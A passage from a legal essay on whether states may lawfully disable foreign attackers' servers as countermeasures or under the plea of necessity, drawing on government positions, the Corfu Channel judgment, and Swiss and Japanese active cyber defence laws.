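Denmark's phrase "procure the cessation" echoes the Commission's commentary and seems to support direct measures. But Denmark also requires "the intention of compelling the offending State to change its behaviour", which in effect means that countermeasures must aim to induce compliance. The British wording doesn't settle the question either. The 2018 and 2021 statements described the purpose of countermeasures as inducing compliance, whereas the attorney general, Suella Braverman, spoke in 2022 of stopping the behaviour. She did not present this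 as a change of position, and it probably wasn't one.

Several governments were also imprecise about when a countermeasure must end. Article 53 requires it to end once the responsible state complies, but the EU declaration requires countermeasures to cease "when the original violation ends", and Denmark and the United States have used similar words. Under that wording, B would have to restore the command server as soon as the shutdown worked. These governments evidently assumed the attacker would stop of its own accord, and so did not think through the case in which the injured state stops it.

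What governments have written about warnings may be better evidence for direct measures. Article 52 lets a state act without notice to "preserve" its rights, but the Netherlands, Italy and Switzerland all write of acting without notice to "enforce" their rights and prevent further damage. Preventing damage is a protective reason for acting, though the three governments use it only to excuse the lack of notice. Their wording is so similar that two of them probably borrowed from the third.

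In 2021 the United Kingdom claimed that a state need not always call on the wrongdoer to comply before taking countermeasures, for example when it relies on secret cyber capabilities. But in the same statement it said that the purpose of countermeasures is to induce compliance. These claims are compatible only if the injured state explains afterwards why it acted, or if the circumstances make the reason obvious.

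Germany accepts that a state may break into foreign systems to explore its options for a countermeasure and check for side effects, as long as this reconnaissance itself meets the requirements for countermeasures. Because secret reconnaissance puts no pressure on anyone, Germany must be judging the purpose of the whole operation rather than of each step. On that approach, B could also disable the command server as the first step in a plan to make A give up the attack.

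The positions issued in 2025 have not settled the matter. New Zealand revised its 2020 statement in June of that year. The main changes concerned collective countermeasures, due diligence and the law of armed conflict, not the purpose of countermeasures, according to MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025). Thailand and South Korea published their first positions the following month. Digital Watch's summary, *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, reports the view, apparently South Korea's, that countermeasures may be needed to ensure "adequate protection" for an injured state disadvantaged by attackers' anonymity. This view supports allowing countermeasures but does not establish that they may stop harm directly, since pressing the responsible state to comply can also protect the injured state.

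Governments have argued much more about who may take countermeasures than about whether countermeasures may stop harm directly, a question almost none of them has raised. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* examines eleven states that have stated views on whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures. It finds that some confuse help requested by the victim with action to defend an obligation owed to all states. Since some governments are imprecise even on a question they chose to address, their wording deserves even less weight on whether countermeasures may stop harm directly.

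### Governments that object

China urged states in 2017 to avoid introducing "force, deterrence and countermeasures into cyberspace", because it feared an arms race. It objected on policy grounds, and only with regard to cyberspace; Dias lists China among the states that accepted countermeasures as part of customary law while the Commission was drafting the Articles. China has since objected more pointedly. In December 2025, after Japan authorised its police and military to disable attackers' devices, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson promised "a solemn response" to any improper act that undermined China's sovereignty, China Diplomacy (2025) reported.

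In 2021, Brazil questioned whether enough states had accepted the Commission's rules on countermeasures for those rules to be customary law, and called for more discussion of whether countermeasures are lawful at all. It also warned that the speed of cyber operations makes the risk of escalation high, and that attackers can disguise an operation as someone else's. A shutdown based on such a mistake would hit an innocent state's systems. Withholding a loan repayment from the wrong state would also be unlawful, but B could correct that more easily.

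The African Union's position is harder to classify. CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* reproduces the text, which the Union's Peace and Security Council issued on 29 January 2024. The Union says that a state may not exercise "enforcement authority" on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activities from that territory, even if the enforcement does no harm. It also treats any unauthorised access to computers in another state as unlawful. On their own, these paragraphs would seem to prohibit B from acting on the server in A.

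But a countermeasure is by definition an act that would otherwise be unlawful, so calling the intrusion unlawful does not settle whether A's earlier breach excuses it. The Union expressly reserved its position on that question. Its members may still accept countermeasures, but the text gives little reason to expect them to welcome direct ones. The Union warns that rules permitting enforcement abroad would in practice be "reserved for the most powerful States", a phrase from the International Court's Corfu Channel judgment. With the Union's 55 members undecided, nobody can claim that states generally accept hack-back as a countermeasure.

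### Operations that stopped the activity

Governments have nevertheless acted against foreign systems. Since 2018 the United States has followed a strategy called "defend forward", under which its military operates in foreign networks to disrupt hostile activity before it reaches American ones. The best-known case concerns the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose employees posed as Americans on social media to influence American politics. The Washington Post reported in February 2019 that US Cyber Command had cut off the company's internet access on the day of the November 2018 congressional elections and for about a day afterwards. President Trump later confirmed the operation.

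The operation looks mainly protective. Cyber Command chose the dates on which false stories about the vote could do the most damage, and there is no sign that it demanded a promise from Russia before letting the company back online. It also applied some pressure, as the New York Times had reported in October 2018 that Cyber Command was contacting individual Russian operatives to tell them it had identified them. That might have discouraged the operatives, but it was not a demand on the Russian government.

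A few months earlier, Congress had authorised the military to disrupt Russian cyber campaigns, which provided a basis in American law. The government does not appear to have published a justification under international law or called the operation a countermeasure. A March 2020 speech by Paul Ney, the Defense Department's general counsel, suggests why. He said that the department's lawyers "may" consider countermeasures, but that the department believed it was often unclear in the time available whether an act was wrongful and which state was behind it. In those circumstances, he said, "countermeasures would not be available".

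"Defend forward" is therefore weak evidence for the direct-action reading. It shows that a powerful state stops operations at their source, but the department did not expect to rely on the law of countermeasures in many of the cases it faced. It does not support the inducement reading either, because Ney's difficulty was with proof, not with the purpose of countermeasures.

The takedown of Emotet in January 2021 had a different legal basis. Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Its operators sold access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. Police from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took over its command servers in an operation coordinated by Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation. They then used the servers to send infected machines an update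 that disabled the malware.

The police presented this as a criminal investigation. They did not need the law of countermeasures to seize servers in their own countries, and no state was accused of running Emotet. The update is harder to justify, because it altered computers in many other countries that had done nothing wrong. Countermeasures could not have excused this, since they are available only against a responsible state. The participants must have thought that the update violated no country's sovereignty, or that the countries concerned would not mind, and apparently none of those countries protested. They would have had grounds to protest under the African Union's view that any unauthorised access is unlawful.

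Dutch policy on ransomware is equally mixed. In October 2021 the foreign minister, Ben Knapen, told parliament that the intelligence services could take attack infrastructure offline, as The Record's *Netherlands can use intelligence or armed forces to respond to ransomware attacks* reports. He added that the military's cyber command could counter-attack "to protect an essential interest of the state". "Essential interest" is a term from the defence of necessity, which can apply even when no state is responsible for the attack. The Dutch government, which gave the clearest example of a direct countermeasure, therefore used the terms of a different defence when discussing attacks by criminals.

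### What silence proves

Any argument that states have accepted direct measures by failing to object to them has to meet the test in the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law. A failure to react counts as acceptance only if it lasts, if the state was in a position to react and if the circumstances called for a reaction. Researchers give a broader warning in a handbook for governments, summarised in HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook*, that others may sometimes interpret a state's silence as acquiescence.

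Silence about these operations rarely meets that test. Other governments learned of the action against the Internet Research Agency from newspapers months later, and the United States made no legal claim for them to accept or reject. Silence about the Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss examples is more likely to meet the test, because they are public and some have been for years. But a government has little reason to protest a hypothetical example in another country's policy paper, particularly when the example does not state the disputed point.

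The same caution applies to the first group in the table. Taken literally, Canada's "only to induce compliance" would exclude a purely protective shutdown. But Canada was contrasting inducement with retaliation, as the Commission had done in 2001, and gave no example to show which measures it would rule out.

### If entering the server breaches no rule

Countermeasures matter only if disabling the server would otherwise be unlawful, and governments disagree about whether it would be. The EU declaration treats respect for sovereignty as a binding obligation, which a state may breach by infringing another's territorial integrity or interfering with its governmental functions. The Netherlands takes the same view but considers the exact boundaries unsettled. The British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, denied in 2018 that any such separate rule exists for cyber activity. In his 2020 speech, Ney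 similarly saw too little state practice to conclude that customary law generally prohibits cyber operations on another state's territory without its consent.

On the British view, B needs an excuse only if the shutdown breaks some other rule, most likely the prohibition of intervention. Intervention requires coercion, and the Dutch government defines the goal of intervention as a change in the target state's behaviour. If B quietly disables the command server to save its patients and wants nothing from A, it is not coercing A in this sense and is probably not intervening. The operation would then be lawful even if B did not justify it as a countermeasure.

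Under the inducement reading, a purely protective shutdown is the hardest to justify as a countermeasure, but here it needs no justification. If B instead keeps the server offline until A makes a promise, B is trying to change A's behaviour and comes closer to intervention, although A could hardly claim that attacking hospitals is a matter it may decide freely. If B does need an excuse, its demand for a promise is what would make the shutdown a countermeasure.

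Whether sovereignty is a binding rule also affects how much weight the British and American statements deserve. Both governments say that countermeasures must induce compliance, but this restricts them little, because they do not think that most of their own operations against foreign servers have to qualify as countermeasures. The requirement restricts Germany more. It has joined the EU in treating sovereignty as a binding rule, so if its agencies breached that rule by disabling a server abroad, Germany would need an excuse, and by its own account a countermeasure must be meant to induce the other state to comply.

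## The Corfu Channel mines and host states that fail to act

So far the responsible state has also been the one doing the harm. But a state can also break international law through a failure to act, by letting other people do harm from its territory, even if nobody can identify them. The International Court of Justice, in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), held Albania responsible for such a failure. It also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by going into Albanian waters and removing the mines itself.

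### Twenty-two mines

The North Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the Albanian coast. The British navy swept it for mines in October 1944, found none, and checked it again early in 1945. In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers passing through. Albania claimed that foreign ships needed its permission to pass, while Britain insisted that the strait was an international route.

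On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the channel. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her back to Corfu. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). On 13 November British minesweepers entered Albanian waters without Albania's consent and cut 22 moored mines.

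Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had done so with Albania's connivance. The Court found neither claim proved, and the minelayers remained unknown. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania had known about the minefield and warned nobody.

The Court let Britain prove this knowledge with indirect evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt, because a victim usually cannot investigate on another state's territory. Albania's control of its waters was not enough by itself. Albanian lookouts had been watching the strait closely. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the whole field would have taken more than two hours. When experts appointed by the Court tested a blacked-out boat on a moonless night, observers at one of the lookout posts saw and heard it.

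The Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. Albania therefore had to notify shipping of the minefield and warn the approaching squadron. A lookout had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, so there was time for a warning even if the mines had been laid only the night before. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for the deaths and damage because it had failed to warn the ships, not because it had failed to clear the mines.

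### Operation Retail

After the explosions, Britain told Albania that it intended to sweep the channel for mines, and Albania refused to allow sweeping in its territorial waters. An international mine clearance board supported a new sweep, but only with Albania's consent. On 10 November Britain announced that it would start in two days. Albania protested and proposed a joint commission to decide which waters formed the channel. Britain went ahead with the sweep, which both governments called "Operation Retail", with an aircraft carrier, cruisers and other warships nearby.

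Britain admitted that a state may not normally sweep mines in another state's waters. It first relied on permission from Greece, since a regional mine clearance board had allotted the area to Greece in 1945. The Court found this unconvincing, partly because nobody had consulted Albania about the allocation. Britain mainly argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before Albania or the minelayers could remove them. It presented this as a right to intervene to help an international tribunal, and later also as "self-protection or self-help".

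The Court rejected both versions. It called the supposed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force", which had led to serious abuses in the past and which only the most powerful states could exercise. On self-help, it held that respect for territorial sovereignty was "an essential foundation of international relations" and that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. The Court accepted that Albania had completely failed to carry out its duties after the explosions, but treated this only as an extenuating circumstance. The judges were unanimous, and the only remedy they gave Albania was the declaration that Britain had acted unlawfully.

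### How much the ruling rejects

Britain committed the violation by sweeping Albanian waters without consent, and a single unarmed minesweeper would probably have committed it too. Although Britain had brought an aircraft carrier and the Court condemned a "policy of force", the Court dismissed Albania's complaint that the fleet was unnecessarily large and did not think Britain had used it to put political pressure on Albania. The ruling is therefore relevant to hack-back, in which a state also acts on another's territory without permission, usually without using force.

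The Corfu Channel judgment is weaker authority against removing a danger. Britain defended the sweep mainly as a way of preserving evidence, and the Court did not discuss whether Britain could have cleared the mines to protect the next ship. Protecting ships would have been a better argument, although they could have avoided the strait while the two governments negotiated, and an airport or hospital under cyber attack often has no similar way to avoid the harm.

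The Court held by fourteen votes to two that the voyage on 22 October, unlike the later minesweeping, did not violate Albania's sovereignty. It did so despite finding that Britain had sent the squadron partly to test Albania's attitude, and had meant to show enough force to discourage Albania from firing again. Britain could thus press Albania to respect its rights, but could not clear mines from Albania's waters itself. This resembles the inducement reading, but a simpler explanation is that Britain had a right to sail through the strait and no right to sweep it, so only the sweep needed an excuse.

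The judgment also predates the modern law of countermeasures. The Court did not ask whether Britain had made a demand, whether the sweep was proportionate to Albania's breach, or whether it was meant to make Albania comply. Its rejection of "self-help" cannot cover every measure now called self-help. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) describes countermeasures as an established part of international law's system of self-help, and the Court itself later set out the conditions for them in the Danube case.

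The judgment still has some relevance despite its age. Tsagourias calls countermeasures "the modern incarnation of reprisals", and the Naulilaa arbitrators had set out the conditions for reprisals in 1928. By 1949, then, the law already excused some otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to a breach. Albania had committed a breach, yet the Court treated its conduct only as mitigation. The judgment does not record that Britain claimed to be taking a reprisal, so it is unclear how the Court would have answered that claim.

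Operation Retail would be difficult to justify as a countermeasure even today. If countermeasures may only press the responsible state to comply, the operation fits poorly, because Britain's apparent aim was to obtain the mines, not to make Albania do anything. Allowing countermeasures to stop harm directly offers limited help, because Albania had a duty to warn shipping, and cutting the mines did not provide that warning. Britain came closer to doing Albania's part when it took two mines to Malta for expert examination, since the Court thought that Albania should have investigated the explosions.

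### A host that ignores requests for help

A server that private attackers use to harm people in another country raises a similar problem. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a worked hypothetical in the Cyber Law Toolkit, a cyber operation disrupts an airport's air traffic control in State B, and an aircraft crashes with scores of casualties. Investigators trace the operation to State A and cannot rule out another attack.

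State A has advanced cyber capabilities, and several other governments have complained that it ignores their requests for assistance. B asks it to identify the attackers, investigate their infrastructure and shut down their command servers immediately. Several days later B announces that it has received no reply. A answers publicly that it attends to all reasonable requests, but that its laws do not let it intervene in privately owned infrastructure. A week later, someone floods hundreds of A's government servers with traffic. People in A can no longer get electronic prescriptions, file tax returns online or buy electronic tickets for public transport.

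The duty from the Corfu Channel case is now usually called due diligence. In CCDCOE's account, a host state breaches it if a cyber operation from or through its territory violates another state's rights, would have been unlawful if the host had carried it out, and has serious adverse consequences. The host must also have known about the operation, or had reason to know, and failed to take feasible measures to stop it. CCDCOE thinks A has probably breached the duty. A knew about the operation from B's request, if not before, and a state cannot rely on its own laws to excuse a breach of international law.

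B may also have a narrower claim under the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty against attacks on civil aviation. The convention requires states to warn one another of suspected offences and assist with criminal proceedings. If A and B are both parties, A's silence may breach the convention even if no general duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace.

Due diligence is attractive to B because B need not prove who the attackers are or that A controls them. Schmitt and Watts (2016) explain in *Beyond State-Centrism* that even financing, training and equipping a group of hackers does not make the group's operations the state's own. B would have to prove a much closer connection, and Lahmann's *"Hacking Back" by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity* (2020) describes how rarely a state can do that while an attack is under way. With due diligence, B needs to show only where the operation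 came from, what A knew and what A failed to do.

These facts can still be hard to prove. The Court in the Corfu Channel case found that Albania actually knew of the minefield, and it could test what a lookout would have seen. CCDCOE is prepared to infer from A's advanced detection systems and its habit of ignoring requests that A should have known earlier. But a government does not inspect all the data crossing its territory the way Albania's coastguards watched one strait. B's evidence is much stronger once A receives a specific and credible request.

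### Whether the duty binds in cyberspace

B can take countermeasures for a lack of due diligence only if A was legally bound to exercise it. Whether A was bound depends on rules outside the Articles on State Responsibility. The general commentary in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) explains that the Articles set out what follows from a breach, while other rules determine what states must do.

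Governments disagree about what those other rules require. CCDCOE lists twelve that had endorsed a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace by 2022: Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. It lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada as having called due diligence a voluntary norm. Canada was still studying whether a binding rule also existed. New Zealand had called the question unsettled, and it revised its position on due diligence in 2025.

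Britain argues that states would not have called due diligence a non-binding norm if they already regarded it as law. In 2015 a United Nations expert group wrote that states "should not knowingly allow" wrongful cyber operations from their territory, whereas a binding rule would say "must not". Israel added that it had seen only voluntary cooperation, which does not show that states feel legally obliged to help.

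That objection is reasonable against a new, detailed rule for cyberspace, but less persuasive as a reason to exempt cyberspace from an old, general one. The International Court based Albania's duty on general principles, including elementary considerations of humanity, and did not look for separate practice on minefields. In 1949 the United Kingdom relied on Albania's knowledge of the danger, and it is hard to see why a state that knows about a minefield must act while one that knows about a server used to crash aircraft need not. There is more doubt when the harm is less serious, or when the host did not know about the server but arguably should have.

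If due diligence is voluntary, A has not breached a general duty towards B, so neither reading of Article 49 helps B unless A has broken a treaty. B may not need an excuse if, as the United Kingdom has argued, sovereignty is not a binding rule in cyberspace either. B is worst off if it must respect A's sovereignty but A has no duty of due diligence.

Some scholars would avoid the problem by treating due diligence as a test of attribution. A state that failed to act would then be responsible for the attack itself, much as if one of its own agencies had carried it out. CCDCOE mentions this proposal but does not adopt it.

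### Pressing the host or disabling the server

CCDCOE assumes for its analysis that B was behind the flooding of A's government servers and that the flooding breached an obligation B owed to A. The flooding fits the inducement reading because it does nothing to the attackers and can protect B's airport only by persuading A to act. CCDCOE says that the flooding's purpose must be "strictly limited to inducing" A to comply, and that B must stop if A supplies the requested information. The flooding is also easy to reverse, because the services can resume once the traffic ends.

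Proportionality is less certain. B can point to the deaths and the danger of another crash. But CCDCOE counts the disruption of prescription and ticketing services against B, because those services have nothing to do with A's refusal to help.

B could instead break into the private attackers' command server and disable it. Schmitt and Watts call hack-back against a private attacker the "paradigmatic example" of a countermeasure against a lack of due diligence. Lahmann also thinks a host's failure to prevent malicious operations "arguably" justifies hack-back as a countermeasure. Yet Schmitt and Watts also write that countermeasures must be designed "solely to compel" the responsible state to end its unlawful conduct. The unlawful conduct here is A's failure to act, and they do not explain how disabling someone else's server would compel A to act.

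On the direct-action reading, B has done what A should have done. This argument is stronger here than when A's own agency carries out the attack, because in that case A's duty is to refrain, and nobody can refrain on A's behalf. Here A has a duty to act. B asked it to shut down the server, and B's technicians can do that as well as A's can.

But B can perform only part of A's duty. It cannot send police to question the attackers or search their offices, and the attackers may rent another server the next day. Due diligence also requires reasonable effort rather than success, and A has still made no effort, even if B has achieved the intended result.

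The inducement reading is harder to satisfy when the server belongs to criminals than when A's own agency carries out the attack. In the agency's case, B could offer to restore the server in return for an end to the attack. But A has little to lose from the shutdown of a criminal server and little to gain from its return. Offering to restore it would also make no sense, since B wants A to keep it shut.

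However, A may care a great deal about foreign agencies entering computers on its territory. B could announce that it will disable every server used against B's airports until A starts answering requests for help. A could then end the intrusions by stopping the servers itself, as due diligence requires. Unlike a single secret shutdown, this open policy could press A to comply. It could therefore satisfy the inducement reading, provided that B limits it to attacks that A is unlawfully failing to stop.

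Without such an announcement, the inducement reading again gives a perverse result, because B may interrupt A's public services but may not disable the attackers' server merely to prevent another crash. Pressure could lead A to change the domestic law it uses as an excuse, but legislation might take months, and the airport would remain in danger throughout.

### The obligation that B breaches

A countermeasure must consist of breaching an obligation owed to the responsible state. Schmitt and Watts argue that disabling the private attackers' server may breach B's obligation to respect A's sovereignty, which covers private as well as government computers on A's territory. A's failure to act can excuse that breach. The attackers still cannot be targets of countermeasures in their own right, because only states can commit the kind of wrongful act that permits countermeasures. The airport's operator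 could not hack back on its own authority, although B could authorise it to act on B's behalf.

Even if sovereignty is a binding rule, not every shutdown breaches it. In the first *Tallinn Manual* (2013), the experts agreed only that an operation breaches sovereignty if it causes damage. Schmitt and Watts would include operations that require someone to replace parts or reinstall the operating system, or that alter or destroy data. They are unsure about briefly flooding a company's server with traffic. B might therefore need no excuse for blocking the attackers' server for an hour, but would probably need one for wiping it.

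B must also avoid destroying the server. Lahmann describes a German proposal that would let defenders disable a server's cooling system so that its components overheat and melt. Schmitt and Watts would treat any physical damage to private infrastructure in another state as a use of force, which countermeasures cannot justify. Lahmann sets the limit higher, at death, injury or significant destruction. On either view, B is safer stopping the server with software.

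Schmitt and Watts argue that B's response must be proportionate to A's lack of due diligence, not to the attack. A did not crash the aircraft, so B may not respond as if A had. This limit restricts B more if it floods A's public services than if it disables one server. A should have shut that server down anyway, so it has little ground to complain that the loss was excessive.

### A host that took reasonable steps

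None of these measures is available as a countermeasure if A did everything due diligence required. Schmitt and Watts give the example of activists who use a third state's infrastructure to attack a company abroad. If that state could stop them only by closing large parts of its national network, it may consider the harm to its own population. It commits no breach if it reasonably decides to keep the network running, even though the attack continues.

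The same is true if A receives B's request at noon and sends police to the data centre by three, only to find that the attackers have moved. B's airport is no safer, but A has complied. The current *Tallinn Manual*, which CCDCOE quotes, accordingly allows countermeasures against a host that is unwilling to stop an operation, "as opposed to unable to do so". Inability matters more here than when a state cannot recall malicious software that its own agency released, because a host that merely lacks the means to stop someone else has done nothing wrong, whereas a state that launched the attack is already in breach.

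A's duty also begins only once it knows, or should know, about the operation. Schmitt and Watts think a host must end operations that are under way or imminent, but need not monitor its networks to prevent every possible one. B therefore cannot take countermeasures against A in the first minutes of a surprise attack, when disabling the server might save the most lives. B can shorten the delay by sending A precise technical evidence and offering help. A will find it harder to plead inability if it refuses that help. If A accepts and the attack still continues, B must rely on a justification that does not require a breach by A, such as necessity.

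## Swiss and Japanese laws on disabling foreign servers, and the plea of necessity

Switzerland and Japan have passed laws that let officials break into a computer abroad to stop a cyber attack. Neither law requires the officials to show first that a foreign state is responsible, or that breaking in will change what that state does. An operation under these laws could still qualify as a countermeasure if the facts fit, but the laws are closer to the plea of necessity, which requires neither a breach of international law nor a known culprit.

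A national law gives officials authority only under domestic law. If their operation breaches an obligation owed to the country where the targeted computer is, their government still needs an excuse under international law.

### Switzerland

In 2020 Lahmann considered Switzerland further ahead than any other country planning to hack back. Article 37(1) of its Intelligence Service Act, which he dates to 2017, applies when someone uses computers abroad to attack critical infrastructure in Switzerland. The Federal Intelligence Service may then infiltrate those computers to "disrupt, thwart, or slow down the access to information" (his translation). The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, decides whether to go ahead.

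These powers clearly cover blocking thieves who are copying a Swiss hospital's records. They probably also cover cutting a command server off from the malicious software it controls, but it is doubtful that they cover wiping the server.

Article 37(1) does not mention making a demand of the other state or trying to influence it. The Federal Council could therefore approve a shutdown that is lawful under Swiss law but does not meet the Swiss government's own definition of a countermeasure. To excuse the shutdown under international law, the Council would have to add a demand or rely on another legal excuse.

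### Japan

Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022 called for powers to enter and neutralise attackers' servers before a serious attack, even one that would fall short of an armed attack. Most of those servers are probably abroad. A Japanese government overview (2025) reports that 99.4 per cent of the attack traffic that police observed in 2024 came from foreign internet addresses, although an address identifies the machine that sent the traffic, not the person controlling it.

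Japan's parliament passed two acts on 16 May 2025. The lower house had approved them in April with the support of three opposition parties, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025). One act deals mainly with attack reports from infrastructure companies and the government's use of communications data. The other amends the laws on the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to let both "access and neutralise" a hostile computer.

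Under the government's outline of the amending bill, the head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary technical knowledge. A designated officer may act after finding communications that are, or appear to be, used for a cyber attack. The need to act must be urgent because inaction could lead to serious harm to life, body or property. The officer can order the administrator of the computer involved to deal with the problem, or can deal with it directly, for example by deleting the malicious program.

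*The Introduction of "Active Cyber Defence" and Its Assessment under International Law* (Yamaguchi, 2025), by a researcher at the defence ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the approvals the Japanese police need. They must normally get prior consent from an independent commission. If there is no time, they may act first and then notify the commission, which reviews what they did. Before acting on a computer abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister, and the commission considers the result of that consultation.

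The Self-Defense Forces act jointly with the police if the prime minister orders them to. The prime minister can give the order only if a highly organised and planned attack from outside Japan targets important government or infrastructure computers, with a strong likelihood of serious damage to national or public safety. The military's special skills or information must also be indispensable, and the commission that oversees the police must request or accept its help. A separate provision covers attacks on the military's own computers. It also covers attacks on the computers of American forces in Japan if the United States requests help.

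A cabinet order set 1 October 2026 as the start date for both acts, including the power to neutralise foreign servers, according to an August 2026 briefing by the security company Trend Micro. Infrastructure companies' reporting duties began the same day, but the system for using communications data belongs to a separate phase, as the lawyer Watanabe (2026) explains in a seminar for compliance officers. Until that system is running, the police will have less help finding the servers they are now allowed to enter.

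### Why Japan's advisers preferred necessity

The Japanese government's expert panel on cyber security (2024) said in its recommendations of 29 November that nobody could settle in advance whether neutralising a foreign server would violate sovereignty, because this depended on the operation's effects and purpose and on the nature of the target. Some operations might breach no rule. For those that did, the panel named countermeasures and necessity as possible excuses, and expected necessity to be easier to invoke in practice. To rely on countermeasures, Japan would have to prove an earlier breach by the other state and show that its response was proportionate to the injury.

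The panel was advising the government, which does not appear to have committed itself to either excuse. According to Yamaguchi, the minister for cyber security, Masaaki Taira, told a parliamentary committee in March 2025 that international law permits such measures "in certain circumstances". That answer leaves both excuses open, which is sensible because Japan may trace some attacks to a foreign ministry and others to a criminal gang.

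The design of the law also suits necessity. The panel recommended building on an existing police law, which officers use to evacuate people in disasters and to deal with dangerous objects. Officers can act under it without knowing who caused the danger, as when they clear a street because of a gas leak. But the police law sets a lower threshold than international law. Serious harm to one company's property may be enough for an officer to act, but it would almost never support a plea of necessity. The consultation with the foreign minister therefore has to filter out operations that Japan could not defend under international law.

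The Japanese government also told parliament that it did not expect the measures to damage servers or stop them performing their normal functions. Such measures would be much milder than State B disabling the whole command server in State A. Yamaguchi recommends testing each measure beforehand, as the FBI did before removing malware from hijacked routers in the United States. The FBI tried its commands on the relevant Cisco and Netgear models to make sure they would not affect legitimate files.

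Germany's plans would have gone further. Lahmann describes an interior ministry scheme with five stages, beginning with ordinary defences such as firewalls. At the third stage, officials would gather evidence about the attacker, and at the fourth they would enter the attacking system to delete stolen data. The idea of deleting stolen data this way was first raised after foreign agents hacked the German parliament in 2015. At the fifth stage, officials could physically destroy a command server. When Lahmann wrote, politicians were still debating whether to create a legal basis for any of these measures. Necessity might excuse the fourth stage in an extreme case, but the fifth could easily amount to a use of force, which necessity cannot excuse.

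### Acting before anyone knows who is responsible

The panel's concern about proof reflects what lawyers call the attribution problem. Attackers can fake digital traces, so investigators need evidence from several kinds of source, and collecting it takes time. Lahmann quotes the scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan: "The quality of attribution is a function of the available time." A hospital under attack has very little time, and the attack may have ended before State B can prove that A's agency is responsible. A countermeasure could then serve only to obtain reparation.

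B may also learn little about the culprit from the server. The panel notes that attackers usually send their instructions through hijacked machines, often in several stages and mostly outside Japan. So the machine B needs to stop may be in a country that has no connection with the attack and has broken no obligation.

Necessity avoids these difficulties because it depends on the danger. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) quotes Robin Geiß and Lahmann, for whom the question is "only what is necessary in order to avert the danger". Unlike a countermeasure, necessity can also excuse harm to third states, for instance if disabling the server in A cuts off communications in a neighbouring country.

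Necessity has no equivalent of the word "induce" either. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker carrying more than 100,000 tons of crude oil, ran aground off Cornwall. After other efforts to contain the oil failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn what remained. Britain was acting directly against the oil, not trying to make Liberia do anything, and it did not matter whether Liberia had broken a rule.

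The *Torrey Canyon* case illustrates necessity better than it serves as a precedent, because Britain did not plead necessity. Schaller reports that neither the ship's owner nor other governments protested, but also that Britain offered no legal justification, saying only that the danger was extreme and that everything else had failed. Those facts fit a plea of necessity, and the International Law Commission later cited the case as an example of one.

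### The conditions of Article 25

Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility prohibits a state from invoking necessity unless it meets every condition. The Commission expected states to meet these conditions only rarely.

The state must be protecting an *essential interest*. Lawyers generally accept that critical infrastructure qualifies, so B's hospitals very probably do. In 2014 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that communications, energy, health care, transport and water were critical. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* argues that a government's own label cannot be decisive, because governments could otherwise escape almost any obligation by calling something critical.

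The interest must face a *grave and imminent peril*. Schaller describes a grave peril as one that would destroy the interest or leave it largely unable to function, and excludes "mere inconvenience, irritation, or minor disruption". The Dutch government's examples, which Yamaguchi cites, are a complete loss of internet access and a severe shock to the financial markets. An attack would qualify if it shut down intensive care, but not if it only delayed appointment letters.

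"Imminent" is harder to define. The Commission's commentary requires the state to establish the danger objectively, not merely fear it. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril could be imminent if its distance made it no "less certain and inevitable". An attack in progress clearly qualifies. Lahmann would treat the danger as imminent while the attackers control their software through a command server, and even after the attack if its consequences still threaten an essential interest, for example because the attackers hold stolen, highly classified information.

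The difficult case is malicious software that has not yet done any harm. The Japanese government gave parliament the example of an infected device that regularly contacts a command server, so the attacker could attack at any moment. A countermeasure would be doubtful because there may not yet have been a breach. Yamaguchi suggests that Japan could treat planting the software as the breach, or respond to an earlier wrong that the same state has not repaired. He thinks necessity could also apply, because the attacker can strike at will.

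That stretches the word "imminent". The ability to attack does not make an attack imminent, and planted software may be there only for spying. Yamaguchi cites earlier research which concluded that finding such software is not enough if its trigger and likely damage are completely unknown. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would instead ask whether the last opportunity to prevent the harm is about to close. Schaller objects that this test makes early action too easy to defend and may not reflect customary law. He has a point, since a state that finds software it does not understand can nearly always say that its last opportunity is about to close.

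The act must also be the only way to protect the interest. Another lawful method rules out the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient. Before disabling a server abroad, B would therefore have to consider blocking the traffic, disconnecting infected machines or restoring its systems from backups. If there is time, it should probably also ask the country hosting the server to shut it down. B could in theory also press A by leaving the loan instalment unpaid, but that would hardly work fast enough to save a patient. Yamaguchi adds that an alternative counts only if it would be effective, and that judges should assess the choice on what the state knew at the time.

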